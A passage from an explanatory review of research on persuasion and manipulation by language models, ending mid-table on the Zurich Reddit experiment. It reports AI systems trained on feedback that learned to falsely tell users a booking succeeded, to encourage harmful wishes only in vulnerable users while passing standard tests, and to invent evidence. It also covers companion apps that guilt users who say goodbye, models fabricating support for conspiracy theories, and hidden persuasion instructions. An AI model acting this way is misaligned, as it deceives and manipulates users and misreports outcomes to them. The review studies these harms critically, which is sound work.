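The effect on accuracy was also modest. In the open models, selection lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, while fine-tuning raised it by 4.9. In the commercial models of the third experiment, selection increased persuasion with no detectable loss of accuracy (−0.3 points). This last result doesn't fit the statement in the paper's summary that methods which increased persuasiveness "systematically decreased factual accuracy".

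Accuracy fell much more after an ordinary product update. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail about how it trained either version to explain the difference.

Selection by the reward model also added 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models. When the researchers compared prompts, they found a gain of 0.30 points per claim. At that rate, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points of the average 2.32-point gain from selection. The rest must therefore have come from something besides the number of claims, unless the selected claims were unusually persuasive.

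To estimate the effect of combining every method, the researchers selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, based on the language model, prompt, training and personal information used. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all conversations. This means roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, though much of the increase probably comes from the prompt to use information.

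### Training on simulated audiences

Most research on this kind of training uses a second language model as the audience, because paying thousands of people to talk to a chatbot is expensive. Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to persuade a larger one. The small model also became more persuasive to two models from other companies, so it hadn't just learned to exploit a weakness specific to Llama. It was still less persuasive than the leading models.

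A simulated audience can also supply information that a real one can't. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, point out that it is hard to tell from the outcome of a conversation which messages produced it. Their method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers to track the simulated person's state of mind after every turn, and rewards each message separately. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) adds a reward term for changes of mind, which made simulated donors less likely to take back a promise to give.

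*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examined how such training affects honesty. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each source text, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning version. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the simulated audience's comments.

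The table shows results for text feedback. "Gain" is how far above 50% the trained model scored against its untrained version. The last two columns give the percentage of texts in which GPT-4o found false or misleading content.

| Task | Model | Gain (points) | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
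| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The trained models were instructed to stay truthful, but one described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The best-known figures from this study are relative increases, which make small changes look large. The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing is Llama's rise from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those rounds it flagged the same number from the trained and untrained models. Qwen's 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is more substantial, from about 17 misleading posts to 49. But Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 28.9%.

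The summary also combines results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deception, but the gain comes from training without text feedback, which raised deception by only 5.7%. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language increased again, by 18% and 19% on average. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Training for success can therefore make a model less honest, but how often this happens seems to depend on the model, the task and the audience.

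The persuasive gain carried over to people in the one case the researchers tested. In 56.2% of 925 comparisons, people said that the trained Llama model's pitch would make them more likely to buy. They didn't have to buy anything, so the test can't show how customers would react if they discovered that the watch case wasn't silicone.

### Training on approval

A chatbot company may care more whether users are satisfied than whether they agree with anything. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it for themselves. After training, the chatbot told them the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

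In another task, users asked a chatbot therapist for support with harmful wishes, such as taking drugs. Only some users rewarded the model for encouraging them. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The descriptions suggested that these users were gullible, but the result held with descriptions that didn't. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original, presumably because nothing in the tests resembled these users.

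The researchers tried using a second model to judge which conversations were harmful and removing those from the training data. This stopped the false booking confirmations, but the chatbot then steered more users away from booking, which the second model was less likely to notice. Adding ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

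All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward harmful replies. The experiments therefore show what a model can learn from such users, but they don't measure how common such users are.

### Why nobody has to ask for deception

None of these experiments rewarded lies for being false, but there is a simple argument for why lies appear anyway. A language model varies its replies, and some of them contain false statements. The reward depends on how the audience reacts, so if the audience reacts well to a false statement and can't tell that it is false, training makes similar statements more likely. True statements are also at a disadvantage, because the number of facts in favour of a product or a borrower is limited, while a model can invent any number of false claims.

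Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, followed up this line of work with a task in which invented facts are easier to identify. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. A larger Qwen model played a juror and stated the probability that it would convict after each of three rounds. The reward was essentially the change in that probability:

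r = μ₃ − μ₀

Here μ₀ is the juror's starting probability and μ₃ is the probability after the third round. With a sceptical juror, who started at 0.1, training raised the average change from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter model, out of a possible 0.9. Invented evidence also rose, from about one claim per trial to more than six. The trained models invented more in two other tasks as well, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

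Honest strategies could succeed too. Across 8,800 trials, logical appeals were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, as were invented evidence and distortions of the real evidence. The reward doesn't depend on whether a strategy is honest, so the model may learn whichever kind is easier to find.

Some of the invention seems to have been unintentional. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether claims the models had made up were true, the models wrongly accepted more of them as training went on, and more when asked in the role of prosecutor. When the researchers also trained the models to recognise their own inventions with near-perfect accuracy, alongside persuasion, the models still used about as many dishonest or coercive strategies as before.

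Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of dishonest or coercive strategy that a judge found in a trial. This cut the number of such strategies by more than half, but the change in the juror's belief grew by only 26% to 27% during training, far less than without the penalty. The true reduction may be smaller, because the same model judged the trials for both the penalty and the final count, and the prosecutor could have learned to avoid only the strategies that model detects.

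This argument doesn't establish whether deception helps persuade people. The trained prosecutor often used phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief", which may work on a language model that has to report a number but would probably puzzle a human juror. In the 2025 experiments with real participants, telling Llama to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, and selecting replies by people's reactions reduced accuracy only slightly. This is weak reassurance, because choosing among 12 drafts optimizes for persuasion much less strongly than reinforcement learning does. None of these studies used reinforcement learning on real people's reactions and then checked the model's claims.

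The period a reward covers also matters. A false claim about a watch case earns the full reward if measurement stops when the customer chooses. The same claim could lower the reward if measurement included returned goods and lost customers, provided that customers found out and the seller could trace the loss to the pitch. Returns can't penalize a false statistic about immigration, because the voter who hears it hasn't bought anything.

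## When does a model's persuasion become manipulation?

A chatbot that invents a repayment rate to win a loan for Amina the bread seller is deceiving the lender, and almost everyone would call that manipulation. But people also use the word for guilt trips, nagging and flattery, which may contain no false statements. Philosophers disagree about what these have in common, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes several answers.

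### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. In an influential version of this view, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. Their definition fits a shopping chatbot that describes rival books with less enthusiasm, but not guilt trips so well, because the target usually knows what the other person wants and how they are trying to get it.

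Others see manipulation as trickery that leads people into a mistake. The mistake may be a false belief, as with a lie, a feeling that doesn't suit the situation, or too much attention to something that hardly matters. A guilt trip counts because the guilt is undeserved or excessive. Nagging is harder to explain this way, since a parent whose teenager keeps demanding a phone isn't mistaken about anything.

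Nagging fits the idea that manipulation is pressure short of coercion, but few philosophers think that all manipulation is pressure. Joel Rudinow (1978) therefore combined pressure with deception, defining manipulation as deceiving people or playing on a supposed weakness of theirs. This definition covers most of the examples but doesn't explain why deception and pressure both count as manipulation. Shlomo Cohen has given up on a strict definition and judges each case by how closely it resembles clear cases of manipulation.

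Many of these accounts require a manipulator to know that the reasons he offers are bad, and it isn't obvious that a language model knows or intends anything. Michael Klenk thinks people manipulate when they influence someone without caring whether their method reveals real reasons, so a manipulator need not know that his reasons are bad. This would apply to a developer who trains a chatbot on a reward that ignores truth, whether or not the chatbot itself knows or intends anything.

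El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, avoid the problem by defining manipulative text instead of a manipulator. A model's output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do.
- It exploits biases and rules of thumb, or misrepresents information.
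- It is likely to damage people's ability to decide well for themselves.

The last condition matters most, because without it a friendly tone would count as manipulation whenever readers followed the rule of thumb that likeable people are right.

El-Sayed and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's decision-making, which they think manipulation always involves. Outcome harm is harm that results from being persuaded, and honest persuasion can cause it too. For example, sound advice to count calories can hurt someone who is already underweight.

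To find process harm, they look for the mechanisms a model uses to persuade. They consider deception and manipulative strategies such as threats or gaslighting the riskiest, and personalisation the least risky. Seeming human, building trust and arranging the user's options fall in between. They admit that this ranking is inexact. Looking for mechanisms is practical because a developer can search a model's replies for them without knowing what happened to the user afterwards.

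### A deadline, a statistic and a goodbye

Suppose that a loan request truthfully says that the loan expires in 35 minutes. A chatbot invents the 99% repayment rate for bakers in Amina's town. And a companion app, a chatbot that people use as a friend or partner, answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" The accounts give different verdicts:

| Account | True deadline | Invented statistic | Guilt at goodbye |
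|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes: the reader can't see that the figure is invented | No: the plea is in plain sight |
| Trickery | Only if it distracts from more important facts | Yes | Yes, if the guilt is undeserved |
| Pressure | No, if the writer didn't set the deadline | No | Yes |
| Deception or playing on a weakness | Only if it exploits a weakness, such as tiredness | Yes | Yes, if it exploits loneliness, for example |
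| El-Sayed and colleagues | Probably not, unless it keeps people from thinking | Yes | Yes |

The invented statistic is the easiest case, but even here the answer depends on how manipulation is defined. Some versions of the trickery account require the persuader to believe the claim is false. Wei and colleagues' trained prosecutor increasingly accepted its own inventions as true, so by those definitions it would become less manipulative as it became more confused. For language models, it makes more sense to ask whether the claim is actually false.

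The accounts differ most on honest emotional appeals. Suppose a charity truthfully describes a hungry child, and a reader feels sad and gives money. If every non-rational influence is manipulative, then so are this appeal and graphic warnings about smoking, a conclusion few people would accept. On the trickery account, the appeal is fine as long as the sadness fits the facts. Keith Dowding's conditions for democratic persuasion are stricter, because they rule out appeals to emotions that the persuader doesn't share. A language model without emotions would always fail this test, even if its description were accurate, while a charity worker who has met the child could pass.

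El-Sayed and colleagues do not clearly say when persuasion becomes manipulation. They say that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account, but their list of manipulative strategies includes evoking negative emotions.

The most sensible test of manipulation seems to be whether the feeling a message evokes fits the facts. Applying this test still requires a view about how much guilt or sadness is appropriate, which depends on people's morals. Someone who believes that the well-off must give away a tenth of their income will consider an appeal for money a fair reminder, even if others consider it a guilt trip.

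### Assistants with a hidden aim

Experiments can show whether manipulative models influence people's decisions, though they can't settle what counts as manipulation. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to make hypothetical decisions with the help of GPT-4o. Some chose a product, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to deal with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that resembled an online scam, or blaming oneself for the conflict. Participants rated the options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

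A neutral assistant tried to help. A manipulative one was told it would earn 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third assistant had the same aim and a list of established psychological strategies. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

| Assistant | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
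|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with a list of strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's summary gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, which still leaves a large difference.)

The list of strategies added nothing here, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, but the experiment doesn't quite show that. Even without the list, the manipulative assistant had the participant's personality traits and instructions to consider the weaknesses that go with them. The experiment also had no assistant that openly argued for a harmful option, so one-sided advice might have worked just as well if the assistant had disclosed its aim. And participants had little reason to resist, because the products had no brand names and nobody spent any money.

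Few people seem to have noticed the assistant's aim. At least three quarters of those who talked to a manipulative assistant found it helpful. In the financial decisions, 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant had no list of strategies, and 28.9% did when it had one. In the emotional decisions, fewer than 10% did in either group. The researchers didn't ask about motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious.

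A much larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), also found that manipulative tactics add little. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. (Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind.) The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements. Some participants talked to a model that had a covert goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards.

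In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, when it had manipulative instructions, compared with 8.8% when it didn't. Yet both versions changed people's views and actions on policy about equally often. The model did clearly better with the manipulative instructions on only one of four measures for investments and one for supplements.

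Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. These are only correlations, as with the strategies on Kiva, but the two studies together suggest that a model with a one-sided goal can influence people without the classic tactics. Searching its replies for guilt trips could therefore miss much of its influence.

### Guilt when a user says goodbye

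Companion apps are a likelier place for guilt, because they present the chatbot as someone with feelings. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user leaves. GPT-4o played the user in 200 short conversations per app and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the reply was manipulative:

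| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's main figure of 37.4% leaves out Flourish, a well-being app, and including it lowers the share of manipulative replies to 31.2%. The figure also depends on what counts as manipulation. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might also say. Without these replies, the share for the five apps other than Flourish would be about a quarter.

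The apps make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so most of their makers have a reason to keep people talking. The audit can't show whether the makers designed these replies. A model might produce them simply because it is playing an affectionate character, and on Character.ai, users create the characters.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

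| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the person a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell | 3.60 | 98 |
| Pretends to grab the person's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Says the person is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Says it needs the person | 0.93 | 42 |

Jessie's plea that it needed the person had the smallest effect of the five manipulative replies. Curiosity explained why "one more thing" worked, and anger explained some of the extra messages, but neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three quarters of the people said again that they wanted to leave, so much of what the study counts as engagement was people politely trying to leave or telling Jessie off.

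These interactions took less than two minutes on average, and participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to. In another experiment with 1,160 people, "one more thing" worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen. We can infer little from this about guilt in someone who has talked to the same companion every day for a year.

Annoyed customers may deter companies from using the cruder tactics. When 1,137 people each read one of these replies, those who saw the plea or the grabbed arm were more inclined to quit the app than those who saw a neutral goodbye. The promise of one more thing had no such effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. The most effective tactic was also among the least risky for the company. On the trickery account, that tactic is manipulative only if the chatbot has nothing more to tell.

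### Arguing for conspiracy theories

A false belief can be a more serious harm than ninety-eight seconds of unwanted conversation. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of these theories as false. A language model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again.

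| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

Every model was allowed to invent evidence except the version with the accuracy instruction. GPT-4o promoted the theories about as well with its safeguards as without them. People also rated its arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory than against it.

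The accuracy instruction cut the share of false claims in favour of the theories from 22.8% to 5.9%, and most of the increase in belief disappeared. This happened partly because the model changed sides. In 14.8% of conversations it didn't argue for the theory, often because the accurate facts led it to argue against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points to produce the overall average:

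0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5

By this rough calculation, a little over half of the reduction came from weaker arguments and the rest from conversations in which the model didn't comply.

Costello and colleagues didn't register this experiment in advance, and they compared its participants with those of an earlier experiment instead of assigning the instruction at random. The new participants were 11 years younger on average, but the arguments against the theories worked about as well in both groups, so the age difference probably isn't the explanation.

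The remaining 7.8 points show that accuracy is a limited safeguard. A model can select suspicious-looking facts, leave out the context and let people draw the wrong conclusion. This is still manipulation under the trickery account, even though a fact-checker would find little to correct in the individual claims.

Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually did not promote a theory when told to, although it too was allowed to invent evidence. It promoted the theory in only 21.4% of conversations, argued against it in 62.5% and refused outright in 15.6%. On average, belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims in these conversations were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude, 82.1% for Grok and 88.6% for Gemini. A capable model can therefore resist such instructions, but only one of the four in this experiment did.

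Corrections worked well too. After the conversation, participants who had heard arguments for a theory were told that the AI might have used false information, and GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims one by one. Among those who had talked to the model without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. However, the correction came within minutes from a system that had the whole transcript, and people deceived by a chatbot at home are unlikely to get such a correction.

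### The same abilities put to good use

The experiments on conspiracy theories are also evidence that persuasion can help people. Arguments against a theory were more likely than arguments for it to change people's beliefs substantially. With the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory, while 7% moved that far towards it. The difference was greater when people wrote an imaginary social media post. After hearing arguments against the theory, the share who would publish a post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2. Arguments for the theory had much smaller effects on posts.

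Simon suggests that public bodies could use such conversations to help people quit smoking. Charities can benefit too, as Claude's fundraising for Save the Children showed. Claude told donors what a donation achieves, which El-Sayed and colleagues would count as rational persuasion if the facts were true and relevant. But donors didn't know whether they were talking to a person. El-Sayed and colleagues consider a model deceptive if it passes itself off as human, and merely leaving people to guess is a borderline case.

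A good result doesn't make every method acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common view is that manipulation is wrong unless something important, such as saving lives, outweighs or cancels the objection. Most people also think it can be wrong even when it benefits the person. This matters for correcting false beliefs, because 4.5% of standard GPT-4o's claims against the theories were themselves false. Someone persuaded by one of these claims ends up with a better belief for a bad reason. The false claims don't seem to be necessary, though, since GPT-4o was about as good at reducing belief when instructed to be accurate.

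### Who is most at risk?

Vulnerable people are the greatest concern, but they are largely missing from these experiments. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition. This was ethically right, but it means the results can't show how a manipulative assistant would affect someone with depression. Akbulut and colleagues leave vulnerable groups and companionship to future research.

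El-Sayed and colleagues cite studies that link susceptibility to persuasion with age, mental health, personality and knowledge of the subject. The newer experiments support only parts of this list. In Sabour and colleagues' study, people with lower self-esteem more often moved to harmful financial options, but the researchers measured more than a dozen characteristics, so this link could be due to chance. People who were unemployed or trusted AI more showed the same tendency, but these results were not statistically significant.

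Costello and colleagues, who had far more data, found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, and people with more education were slightly harder to persuade. Age, politics and religiosity had no reliable link to how easily people were persuaded. All the participants were adults who were unsure about a theory, so teenagers or committed believers might react differently.

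The risk depends on how often people meet a manipulative message as well as how susceptible they are to it. De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three collections of chatbot logs, and in more than half of the longest ones. A companion chatbot that manipulates users when they say goodbye would therefore reach its most devoted users most often. It is unknown whether these users are also the easiest to keep from leaving, since the people who talked with Jessie had done so for 15 minutes at most.

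## How far do the effects carry over outside experiments?

People rarely talk to a chatbot to have their minds changed. In most of the experiments so far, researchers paid them to talk to one. Because they are paid, participants stay for about ten minutes and keep to one topic. They also hear nobody argue the other side.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and then accepting it. Nearly everyone in a paid experiment receives the message, so the results mainly measure acceptance, not whether people would receive the message outside the experiment.

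A chatbot could also be more persuasive outside experiments. People may trust an assistant they use every day, and it can return to a subject over months. A realistic test therefore has to run for weeks and let people talk about whatever they like.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran such a test. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks:

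- Stealth (1,422 people): the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions.
- Control (1,106 people): the chatbot had no such instruction.
- Single conversation (632 people): the chatbot had no such instruction either, but the final survey included one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

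The hidden instruction allowed at most one brief mention per conversation, and only where it fitted. For example, if someone asked about automation and jobs, the chatbot could add that basic income was one idea under discussion and give a sentence or two for or against it. Participants earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations, but they chose the subjects themselves.

| | Stealth, eight weeks | One open conversation |
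|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for paying $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The stealth effect is barely significant, and the one-point change in support could be anything from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

One reason for the small effect is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, although Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic because it touches on jobs, money and automation. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics story and suggestions for conversations about money, which helped raise the share to 60% by the end of the study. Many political topics would come up even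 less often. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%.

But rarity explains only part of the gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it influenced only those additional people, its average effect on them was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of 0.36. They also received a much weaker message, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

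An earlier trial on the same platform suggests that a full conversation can change attitudes even when the persuasion is hidden. Researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either quietly favoured it or gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

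Timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes, while a stealth participant might have last read about basic income weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect faded over a month as in the earlier experiments on political opinions, it would shrink from 0.36 to between 0.12 and 0.14. Part of the tenfold difference may therefore be due to fading. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later, which would have helped to settle this, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

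It is also unclear whether repeated mentions persuade people more. Velez and colleagues found that people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings saw more than twice as many persuasive mentions as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the whole stealth effect.

The stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The researchers conclude that hidden persuasion could drive customers away. This is possible, but the group's trust and actual use didn't measurably fall, and a shift of 0.13 points hardly suggests that most people noticed anything.

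A company could go further than the experiment did by training a model to persuade, favour biased sources, or tilt answers on many subjects at once. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. But the researchers paid people to keep talking and picked an issue on which few Americans have firm views, so the same instruction would probably have less effect in an election.

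### Reach multiplied by effect

The total influence of a message is the number of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect on each person. Chen and colleagues give figures for both in a 2025 study. In one of their experiments, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper university fees by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained after five weeks. A three-minute video of a teacher had about the same effect.

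The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms to see how many people would talk to a political chatbot. One advertisement, which offered a dollar for a conversation, reached 8,253 people and produced 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages. If it reached 130 million American adults and they responded at the same rate, about 1.15 million would talk to the chatbot, and a 5-point effect would change about 57,000 minds.

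| Method | People reached | Lasting effect (points) | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of YouTube advertisements | 42 million | 0.05 | 21,000 |
| Chatbot conversations through Meta advertisements | 1.15 million | 5 | 57,000 |
| Chatbot conversations with all American users of Prolific, a site for paid studies | 110,000 | 5 | 5,500 |

Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and video advertisements $100. Simon cites almost the same figures as a sign that persuasion is now cheap, at least in theory. But the comparison assumes that chatbots would keep their whole effect in real life, while advertisements would keep only 1% of the effect measured in a survey. The 1% was the lowest answer Chen and colleagues received when they asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect would survive, and the median was 14%.

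With the median answer, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter instead of $100. The same cut would raise the cost for chatbots to between about $340 and $530. A smaller cut may be appropriate for chatbots, since someone who agrees to talk to one is at least attentive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could be overstating the chatbots' effect, because people who came through Meta engaged less than the paid participants. Their figures are stronger evidence that attention is scarce than that chatbots are a cheap way to persuade voters.

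A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay to reach people. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose 100 million voters in one country use the same chatbot, and its owner adds a hidden instruction like the one about basic income. A one-percentage-point effect would change a million people's position on the policy, though the margin of error runs from no effect to 3.7 million people. The figure would probably be lower for an election. According to Anthropic data that Velez and colleagues cite, only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting. Even so, a very small effect could matter in a close race if one company controls what so many people read.

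Such a company could have its chatbot bring up politics more often, but people would be more likely to notice. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and news outlets soon reported it.

### Campaigns, influence operations and scams

Political campaigns and foreign governments don't have a company's access to users. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if language models were as persuasive in the real world as in experiments, their effects should have been visible in the American midterm elections of November 2026.

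Campaigns have tried using AI to text voters. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes companies that train bots to sound like a candidate and exchange texts with thousands of voters at once. The bots also collect information about what each voter wants. Some people in the political texting business expect this to transform campaigning, while others think voters will find AI texts as annoying as the old ones. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes the aim as mainly to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

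According to CBS figures that Tadepalli cites, 1.7% of the voters targeted in one campaign replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That makes 17 to 34 long exchanges for every 10,000 voters targeted. If these exchanges had the lasting 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues measured, the campaign would gain one or two votes from those 10,000 voters.

Tadepalli's other evidence from the midterms is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it from Republicans, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But an advertisement with AI-generated pictures doesn't adapt to the voter as a conversation can. Many other things influence an election, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a half-point gain for Republicans.

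Foreign influence operations have had little visible success either. OpenAI's first report documented five that used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Tadepalli notes that many operations have had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These reports cover only what OpenAI detected, but they suggest that fluent text doesn't attract an audience. Simon argues that getting attention is harder than persuading people who are already listening, and that this limits good uses of persuasion as well as bad ones.

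Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to signs from outside the lab than to the experiments. Linch's best guess is that language models fall between an average person and an average professional at persuasion broadly defined, including attracting attention and building relationships. Sceptics and people who worry about AI persuasion can therefore agree that models out-persuade people when somebody listens, but disagree about how often that will happen.

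Scams and sales can succeed without persuading the average person, though. Chen and colleagues spent $3.68 on each conversation that they attracted without offering money, including about five cents to run the model. At that price, a scammer who takes $1,000 from each victim breaks even if one conversation in about 270 succeeds. If spam brings in the conversations at almost no cost, one in 20,000 is enough. A success rate that low wouldn't show up in a survey of public opinion, but the scams could still ruin many people.

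For charities, the calculation depends on the size of the gift. Claude's conversations for Save the Children raised donations by about 21p per person, far less than $3.68, but donors in that experiment could give no more than £1. A charity with a list of willing supporters would also pay much less for their attention.

### The secret experiment on Change My View

Another reply to Tadepalli is that people don't notice hidden influence when it works. In the best-documented case, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on Change My View between November 2024 and March 2025. On this Reddit forum, people award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. The researchers, who remained anonymous, summarised their preliminary results in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

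For each post, language models wrote 16 replies, and another model chose the one to publish. The researchers randomly assigned posts to three versions:

| Version | Share of comments that earned a delta |
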